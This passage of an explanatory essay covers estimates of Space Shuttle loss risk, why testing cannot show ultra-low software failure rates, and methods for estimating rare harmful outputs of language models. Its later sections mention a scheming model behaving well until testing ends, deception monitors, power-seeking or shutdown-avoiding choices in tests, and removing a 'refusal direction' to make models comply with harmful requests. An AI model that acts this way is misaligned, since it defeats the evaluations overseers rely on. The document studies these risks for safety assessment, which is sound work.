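| Chance of loss per flight | Who gave it | Expected losses in 135 flights | Probability of two or more |
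|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins study, lower value | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins study, higher value | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax | 3.9 | 90% |

Suppose someone in 1981 was 99.9% sure of the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and gave the other 0.1% to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. After the second loss, this person should have been only 0.4% confident in the managers' estimate.

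We can't conclude much more than that from the flight record. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which is consistent with both the engineers' estimate and Weatherwax's. Feynman claimed only that the risk was "of the order of a percent".

### Erosion as a "safety factor of three"

Long before Challenger, NASA had evidence against the 1 in 100,000 estimate from flights that landed safely. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists 14 of 24 earlier flights on which the booster seals had not worked properly. On some, hot gas had eroded the O-rings. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a full radius, so officials wrote of "a safety factor of three".

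Feynman objected that engineers use a safety factor to allow for loads and flaws they can't foresee. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings, likewise, weren't designed to erode at all. NASA also had a formula to predict the erosion, but it had been fitted to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice as high as the fitted curve. Nobody understood why the erosion varied so much from flight to flight.

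According to NASA engineering slides, NASA's reviewers judged the earlier seal damage to be "in family", meaning within previous experience, before Challenger's launch. The joint that failed was at or below 28°F (−2°C), far outside that experience.

The safe landings were weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates, because the probability of 24 flights without a loss is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. The damaged seals should have moved opinion strongly toward the higher risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later calculation in which the risk analyst Stan Kaplan showed that NASA could have derived a much higher probability of failure from the near misses before Challenger.

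Something similar happened with the turbine blades in the main engines. The original rule, borrowed from civil aviation, allowed an engine to run for half as long as two test engines had run without failure, and a crack in a blade counted as a failure. When blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest time at which inspectors had found cracks, without halving it. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some then argued that only a blade that broke completely should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

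Feynman could not tell whether managers exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect its funding or sincerely believed it was as safe as they said. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that they believed it and had followed the rules. In her account, the damage came to seem normal over a series of formal reviews, with slightly more accepted at each one. She called this the "normalization of deviance". If she is right, checking that the managers were honest would not have been enough.

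### NASA's estimate in hindsight: about 1 in 10

After Challenger, NASA resumed probabilistic risk assessment. A 1988 study for the agency put the chance of losing a Shuttle during launch and deployment of its payload at 1 in 78, uncertain by a factor of 2. NASA flew 110 more missions after Challenger and lost one Shuttle. At 1 in 78 per mission, the expected number of losses was 1.4, but the actual loss happened on re-entry, which the study did not cover.

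NASA's estimates then became more optimistic. The New York Times (2005) lists figures of 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, in 1998, 1 in 254. But the Shuttle became more dangerous in 1998. To comply with a directive against using Freon, NASA had changed how it applied insulating foam to the external fuel tank. More foam broke off and hit the vehicle, and analysts later calculated that this had raised the total risk by about 80%. A piece of foam from the tank made the hole in Columbia's wing.

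That calculation comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a retrospective assessment that NASA made at the end of the program. Hamlin applied the then-current risk model, which included 30 years of flight experience, to the vehicle as it had been at earlier dates. The estimated chance of losing the vehicle was 1 in 12 for the first flight, about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger, and 1 in 90 by the end of the program. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents had exposed them.

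Hindsight may have made these early figures somewhat too high. A risk of 1 in 10 per flight implies an average of 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights and a 27% chance of one or none. So NASA may have been lucky, but a model built after two accidents is also likely to give those two kinds of accident plenty of weight.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to remove the hindsight from Hamlin's analysis. They reran it as if neither accident had happened, giving booster failures and debris strikes the low probabilities they had by the end of the program. They found that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have shown at the time. Such an assessment would therefore have put the risk near 1 in 50.

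*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) excerpts an interview in which the Shuttle program manager, John Shannon, said of the new figures, "There was no way to know at the time". He was right about the 1 in 10. But an estimate of 1 in 50 would not have required knowledge of the future, and it is still 2,000 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

### The record of similar rockets

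Ullian got close to the truth without a model of the Shuttle. He took the base rate, the frequency of failure among similar systems, and adjusted it slightly. In the first 25 flights, one booster out of 50 failed, which happens to match the figure of 1 in 50 for mature rockets. Over the whole program, one out of 270 failed. The figure of 1 in 100 for carefully built rockets would have predicted 2.7 booster failures, so even that was probably a little pessimistic, at least after NASA redesigned the joint.

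A base rate has the advantage of including failures that the rockets' designers did not foresee. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or 1 in 11. This is very close to Hamlin's result for the early Shuttle, although most of those rockets carried no crew and a failure often meant only a lost satellite.

The committee that overruled the Wiggins analysts had reason to adjust the historical failure rate, because the Shuttle's boosters were newer than most rockets in the record and NASA inspected them more carefully. Every base rate needs some adjustment for such differences. Feynman divided the rate by about 2 for maturity and by another 2 for special care, whereas the committee divided it by at least 17. A larger reduction needs stronger evidence, and the worn O-rings were evidence against one.

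The agreement between the engineers' 1 in 100 and the final record is also partly luck. A record of solid rockets contains no information about heat shields, whose failure caused the second loss. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a study of the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the early 1990s. The analysts attributed about 10% of the total risk to the tiles and identified debris from the tank's insulation as one cause of damage. Foam from that insulation destroyed Columbia about a decade later, although it hit a carbon panel on the wing's edge instead of a tile.

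No one could use the record of rockets to estimate the risk from the Shuttle's computers either. Feynman examined how NASA checked their software and judged the process to be "of the highest quality". He had good reasons, including an independent team that tried to find faults in every release. But *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the main flight software still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when Challenger flew. Testers found one of them six weeks after the accident. It had been there since the first flight, and in certain emergencies it would have cut off the fuel to the Shuttle's steering jets, which the backup computer could not have restored.

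## Flight software: why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Software also helps to fly airliners, and American rules require the manufacturer to show that any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems is "extremely improbable". A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), equates "extremely improbable" with the aviation limit mentioned earlier, about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour.

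The limit of one failure per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 system failures that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. Because the limit applies to each kind of failure, an aircraft with 100 of them could have a total risk 100 times higher than the limit.

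For a pump or a valve, engineers can calculate such a figure from records of how often parts wear out. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the first flight and have no effect until a particular input triggers them. Two papers explained why testing can't establish a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour for software: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), written at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

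### Testing without a failure

Although the program itself is deterministic, its inputs vary unpredictably, so its failures look random from outside. If the failure rate is a constant $r$ per hour, the probability of no failure in $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-rt}.$$

Suppose a tester wants 99% confidence that the rate is below $r$. The test must be so long that a program with rate $r$ would get through it only 1% of the time. Setting $e^{-rt} = 0.01$ gives

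$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{r} \approx \frac{4.6}{r}.$$

For $r = 10^{-9}$ that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a single failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the test would still take more than 50 years. Butler and Finelli took a requirement ten times stricter, $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight, and calculated that a program that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

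For 95% confidence, the tester replaces $\ln 100$ with $\ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. This is the "rule of three": after $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per test is about $3/n$.

If a language model gives no harmful answer to 10,000 test prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the model answers a billion queries a day, the test result is compatible with up to 300,000 harmful answers a day. A developer would need about $10^{19}$ prompts without a failure, or 30 million years of traffic at that rate, to show by testing that the model meets the earlier limit of $2.7 \times 10^{-19}$ catastrophes per query.

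Testing is much more practical for systems that rarely have to act. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor might need to work on all but 1 in 10,000 demands, and 46,000 simulated demands without a failure would show that with 99% confidence. Butler and Finelli found that their estimate of a million years of testing falls to 1.3 years if the program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. This doesn't help the aircraft manufacturer, because a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second. But the shutdown example supports Ashmore's more moderate position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worried that a manufacturer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where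 a number is available.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

A 95% confidence limit means that a program with a failure rate above the limit would probably have failed the test. This is different from a 95% probability that the tested program's failure rate is below the limit. To calculate the probability that it is below the limit, the tester also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test.

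Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who knows almost nothing, and represented this by giving every failure rate the same weight. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the observer's distribution for the rate $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that distribution:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

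With $t = t_0$ this is one half. So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and one chance in a million of running for a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior is rather unrealistic, because it gives as much weight to absurdly high failure rates as to low ones. They therefore considered an observer who is more confident in the program before testing. Suppose the program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer then gives it a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

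### Learning from the bugs

Most programs fail in testing, and programmers then fix them. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the program's reliability after the latest fix. These models can be accurate for modest targets. At $10^{-9}$, further testing and fixing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

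Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six programs from an earlier experiment. The first program had failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug that had to be removed ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

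Fixing a bug can also introduce a new one. Most growth models ignore this or assume that it averages out, but in a safety-critical program a single bad fix could do more harm than all the earlier fixes prevented. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards, which would again require an impractical amount of testing.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

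Another way to avoid the impossible test is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions run together and vote. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million and the majority decides. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, although nobody has tested any version beyond a few million inputs.

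Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

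Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. Programs from different universities shared faults, so a common teacher wasn't the only cause. Littlewood and Strigini point out that failures also coincide because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two share no fault.

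Voting would still have helped a great deal. Suppose three of the 27 programs are picked at random, and the system fails whenever at least two of them fail. Knight and Leveson's counts then give about 37 failures per million cases, compared with 702 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about one failure per million. Three versions were therefore roughly 19 times better than one, far short of the factor of more than 600 implied by the independence calculation that people wanted to rely on.

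Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small problem and that other applications might differ. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding.

They also explain why experiments can refute independence in unreliable programs but can't confirm it in extremely reliable ones, where the assumption matters most. Suppose single versions fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, a three-version system should fail about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose common faults actually make it fail once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might then conclude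 that the versions were independent. Confirming independence would require the same impossible amount of testing.

Interest in the method has revived because language models write programs cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. If the same model writes them all, the versions may well share mistakes more often than those written by the 27 students did.

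### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something about a program besides its test results, such as who wrote it and how carefully. A standard Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but only if the assessor gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could honestly say how much more likely they think a rate of $10^{-9}$ is than a rate of $10^{-10}$.

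Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only those beliefs for which there is good evidence, such as "I am 90% sure that this program has no fault that could cause a catastrophe". Many complete priors are consistent with that statement. The method updates each of them on the test results and keeps the least favourable answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general formula for this worst case.

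Take the assessor who is 90% sure that the program is free of dangerous faults and has no opinion about the other 10%. The program then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. Applied to this example, the formula puts the whole 10% on a single failure rate, the one most damaging to the claim the assessor wants to make:

| Claim | Most damaging failure rate | Chance of failure in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
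| No failure in the next 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,400 hours | 2.6% |
| No failure in the next billion hours | 1 in 72 million hours | 10% |

The method does well for the short period, where the ignorant observer in Littlewood and Strigini's example would have put the chance of failure at 50%. For the long period, the test doesn't help, because a program that fails once in 72 million hours passes a 1,000-hour test almost every time. The assessor's doubt stays at 10%. Anyone claiming a 99% chance of a billion hours without failure must be 99% sure before testing begins that the program is essentially perfect.

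It is hard to see what evidence would support such a belief. A company might point to its record. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that its next product will meet the target at $(n+1)/(n+2)$ if $n$ earlier products built with the same method all met it and nothing else is known. To reach 99%, the company needs 98 earlier successes, and each of those products must already have been shown to be ultra-reliable. A mathematical proof that the program matches its specification is stronger evidence, but the proof may contain a mistake, and the specification may leave out something about the real world. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable and expect expert judgement to remain part of such cases.

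The method is also conservative only about what it varies. Salako and Muhammad assume that test results are independent, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.

### Certification without the number

Aviation regulators don't ask manufacturers to prove the billion-hour figure for software. The industry's software guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, say that methods for estimating the probability of software errors do not give results "in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Manufacturers instead follow a controlled process of specifying, reviewing and testing, which is stricter when a failure would be more serious. The FAA allows this for complex systems because nobody can test all their possible states. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demand a very low probability but accept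 evidence that falls far short of showing it.

The FAA answers that combining fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numerical analysis has worked in service since Concorde. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it doesn't confirm the figure of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that implies about 100 million flight hours for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, no failures in those hours would show only that the failure rate was below 3 in 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target.

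Under British nuclear guidance, by contrast, analysts could never assume that a safety-critical program failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had built it. If the plant needed a lower probability of failure, the designers had to add separate safety mechanisms and check that one common cause couldn't disable them all.

### What carries over to a language model

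A developer can test a language model far faster than an aircraft manufacturer can test a flight computer, since thousands of copies can answer prompts at once. Ten million prompts without a failure would give a 95% limit of 3 in 10 million. Importance sampling, which concentrates the tests where failures are likely, may reduce the number of prompts needed. But the $3/n$ limit holds only under assumptions that are harder to satisfy for a language model than for a flight computer.

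The test prompts have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. For everyday use of a chatbot, a developer can come close by sampling recent conversations, at least until people start using it for something new. Test prompts don't resemble misuse, because attackers look for the prompts that work. Suppose some odd phrasing gets a dangerous answer one time in 100, and none of the 10,000 test prompts uses it. An attacker who finds it will use nothing else, and will see a failure rate 33 times higher than the limit from the test. Test results are also a poor guide to a scheming model that can tell when it is being tested, because it has a reason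 to behave well until the test is over.

Testers also have to recognise failures. Knight and Leveson could check every answer against a trusted program, but there is no such program for most of what people ask a language model to do. If graders notice only a fraction $d$ of the harmful answers, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $3/(nd)$. With 10,000 prompts and graders who catch one failure in ten, the limit is 0.3% instead of 0.03%. If they never catch a certain kind of failure, such as sabotaged code that looks like an honest mistake, the test puts no limit on its rate.

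The assumption that the system stays the same comes closest to holding, because a developer can keep a given version's parameters fixed. But developers also change the instructions, tools and filters around the model, and regularly replace the model itself. Strictly, each change resets the count of failure-free tests to zero. The count should certainly restart when a developer retrains a model on the prompts it failed, and retesting it on those prompts gives little evidence about how it handles others.

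Finally, 10,000 prompts can amount to far fewer independent tests. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and produces 100 variations of each by changing names and details, the model may respond the same way to every variation of a scenario. If it does so for all 100 scenarios, the developer has only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%.

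## Rare harmful outputs of language models: sampling, reweighting and extrapolation

A language model that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million will usually pass a test of 10,000 prompts. If people then send it a billion queries, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers. Researchers have recently developed several ways to estimate such low rates without sending millions of test prompts.

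Much of the randomness comes from the model itself. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token from a probability distribution. The same query can therefore get a refusal a thousand times and dangerous instructions the next time. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ of getting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer in $n$ queries is

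$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

When all the $p_i$ are equal, this is the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ from the first section. If $p$ is one in a million and there are a million queries, the probability of at least one harmful output is about 63%. In practice the $p_i$ differ enormously, and a few risky queries can account for most of the total risk.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable token at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B,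 the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% as Llama-3.1-8B on the first test but 64% on the second, a difference that one answer per request did not reveal.

To estimate a failure probability $p$ to within about 10% by repeated sampling, testers need to see roughly 100 failures, which takes about $100/p$ answers. For a probability of one in 100,000, they would have to generate and grade about 10 million answers.

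Developers mostly estimate failure rates by counting failures, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). OpenAI ran a monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of the answers as deceptive. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer. A count of zero gives an upper limit on the rate but no estimate of it.

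### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In importance sampling, testers draw answers from a second model that gives harmful answers often, and then correct for the difference between the two models. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the second model does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. After drawing $k$ answers from the second model, the testers estimate the original model's probability of a harmful answer as

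$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The fraction $p/q$ is the weight of an answer. Testers who can run both models can calculate it exactly, since each model assigns a probability to every token.

Suppose, for example, that a model can respond to some request in only three ways:

| Answer | Original model | Unsafe version | Weight | Number in 500 samples from the unsafe version |
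|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 40% | not needed | 200 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 200 |

The estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0001 + 200 \times 0.0002}{500} = 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. If the testers had drawn 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

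The result depends on the unsafe version giving the same harmful answers as the original. Suppose it writes harmful answer A 60% of the time and harmful answer B only once in 10,000 times. In 95% of tests, B never appears among the 500 samples and the estimate is 0.00002, five times too low. In the other 5%, B usually appears once, with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate is about 16 times too high. The method is unbiased, so the average over many tests is right, but every individual test gives a wrong answer. In most tests, the testers see about 300 harmful samples with nearly equal weights and have no reason to suspect a problem.

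Angell and colleagues build their unsafe version by partly removing a "refusal direction" from the network's internal activity, which makes the model refuse less often. This direction is the difference between the network's average activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Removing too much of it would make the unsafe version so different from the original that a few samples would dominate the estimate. They therefore also mix the two models' probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens of an answer and the original write the rest. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

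With 1,000 samples per request, most of Angell and colleagues' estimates agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They also tested two of the models on questions that invite flattery or made-up facts, with 20 questions for each. On these questions, importance sampling had the greatest advantage when bad answers were rarest.

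The 10,000 directly sampled answers are a weak check at the bottom of this range. A request with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 produces one harmful answer on average, but observing one is compatible with true probabilities from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000, that would exclude 37% of requests, and the direct estimates for the rest would average 1.6 times the true value.

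A separate test gives a rough idea of how large the method's errors are. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with about 1,000 samples, for three kinds of harmful request whose true probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%. Its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but even the largest error is only a little over a factor of two, which would be excellent for most numbers in a safety case.

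Rewording a request made far more difference. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer at about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest paraphrase. They confirmed by direct sampling that the paraphrases with the highest estimates quickly produce harmful answers, but nobody could confirm the lowest estimates that way, one of which was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. An estimate that low might be right, or the unsafe version of the model may not have produced the original model's most likely harmful answers, as in the example with answer B.

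### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling measures the risk of queries that testers already have. A deployed model also receives queries that nobody tested, and the riskiest of a billion queries is likely to be much worse than the riskiest of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how much the worst query's risk grows as the number of queries increases.

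Their method starts by measuring the probability of a harmful answer for every test query, even when it is tiny. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel. Let $Q(n)$ be the level of risk that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Their assumption then amounts to

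$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten points.

Suppose one query in 10 has at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of getting a harmful answer, one in 100 has at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4.5}$. With each step, the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its previous value. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has a risk of about $10^{-3.4}$, or 0.04%. For 100,000 queries the figure is 0.3%, and for a million it is 1.3%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

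Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models, each before and after safety training. To save computing time, they usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information.

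When forecasts for 90,000 queries were based on 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all sample sizes the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the average error measured in percentage points was under two. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. These were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

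The fixed sentence is an unrealistic target because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The average error for the riskiest query fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would get such an answer more than half the time.

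They obtained similar accuracy for misaligned choices. They assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet various roles, such as health assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was about 15%, but 55% when the model had not yet favoured the bad option in the test sample. They acknowledge that a model's choice on a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

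The longest of these forecasts covered 900 times as many queries as the test sample. Forecasts of the total risk went up to 500,000 queries, but only by reusing the same 100,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work because it needs only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic graph. But the line is determined by ten points, and in one of their experiments the forecasts were too high, with an error that grew with the distance extrapolated.

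An error in the line matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose the exponent in the invented example really shrinks to 0.7 or 0.8 of its previous value at each step after the first 1,000 queries, instead of 0.75. The riskiest of a million queries then has a risk of 2.9% or 0.5%, instead of 1.3%. But the share of queries that get a harmful answer more than half the time is one in 38 billion or one in 1,300 trillion. At a billion queries a day, such a query would occur every few weeks in the first case and about once in 3,600 years in the second.

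The two methods can be combined by extrapolating from probabilities estimated with importance sampling. Angell and colleagues tried a version of this, using 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test if they split the paraphrases at random, because almost every request in the second group would then have had a very similar one in the first.

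### Other methods, and how far down researchers have checked them

Subset simulation, which engineers have used for over two decades to study structural failures, splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely. If a conversation must pass through five stages to end in a harmful answer, and one in ten of those that reach each stage gets through it, the overall probability is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Testers can measure each factor of 0.1 with an ordinary sample, so five samples of 20,000 replace the 10 million answers direct sampling would need.

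The stages are hard to define because there is no obvious measure of how close a conversation is to a harmful answer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a safety classifier's internal state resembles its state on known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. For groups of users in which at least 1 in 1,000 is an attacker, its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true errors may be considerably larger.

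Liu and colleagues instead generate many answers in parallel. At intervals, their weighted ensemble method copies the partial answers that seem likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others. If it makes ten copies of an answer with a weight of 0.01, each copy gets a weight of 0.001, so the total probability stays the same. The original model generates all the text, and the estimate is unbiased even if the method copies the wrong answers.

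Reweighting is efficient only if the sampling distribution is chosen well. For a tiny model that writes children's stories, the probability that one opening led to a toxic story was about 1 in 80,000. The best versions of the method needed half as many samples as direct sampling to estimate it, while others needed more. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues tested only probabilities of 1 in 400 or higher.

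One advantage is that testers can change the definition of harm after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, the true rate rose about sevenfold. Their old samples still gave estimates within 15% of the new rate, whereas those from importance sampling gave estimates less than half the new rate. An unsafe model tuned to produce one kind of harm rarely produces the kinds that the new definition adds.

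*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests estimates of the lowest probabilities checked so far, down to one in a billion. Its method retrains a copy of the model until the rare event becomes common, keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original, and then uses importance sampling to estimate the event's probability in the original model. This requires the model's weights and a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. For events rarer than one in 10 million, on average 95% of the estimates on the smaller of two models were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. However, the tests were limited to events whose probability could be established independently, such as whether particular tokens appear in a text, and a harmful answer is much harder to define.

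Two other methods use a less safe version of the same model, which developers usually have. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that no longer tends to refuse. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request when the unsafe copy has a large weight, then extrapolate the trend to a weight of zero. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that it may not be in other settings.

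They used up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to tell which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. This tests whether the method ranks requests correctly, so estimates that were all 100 times too high would do equally well. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they used the unsafe copy without the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

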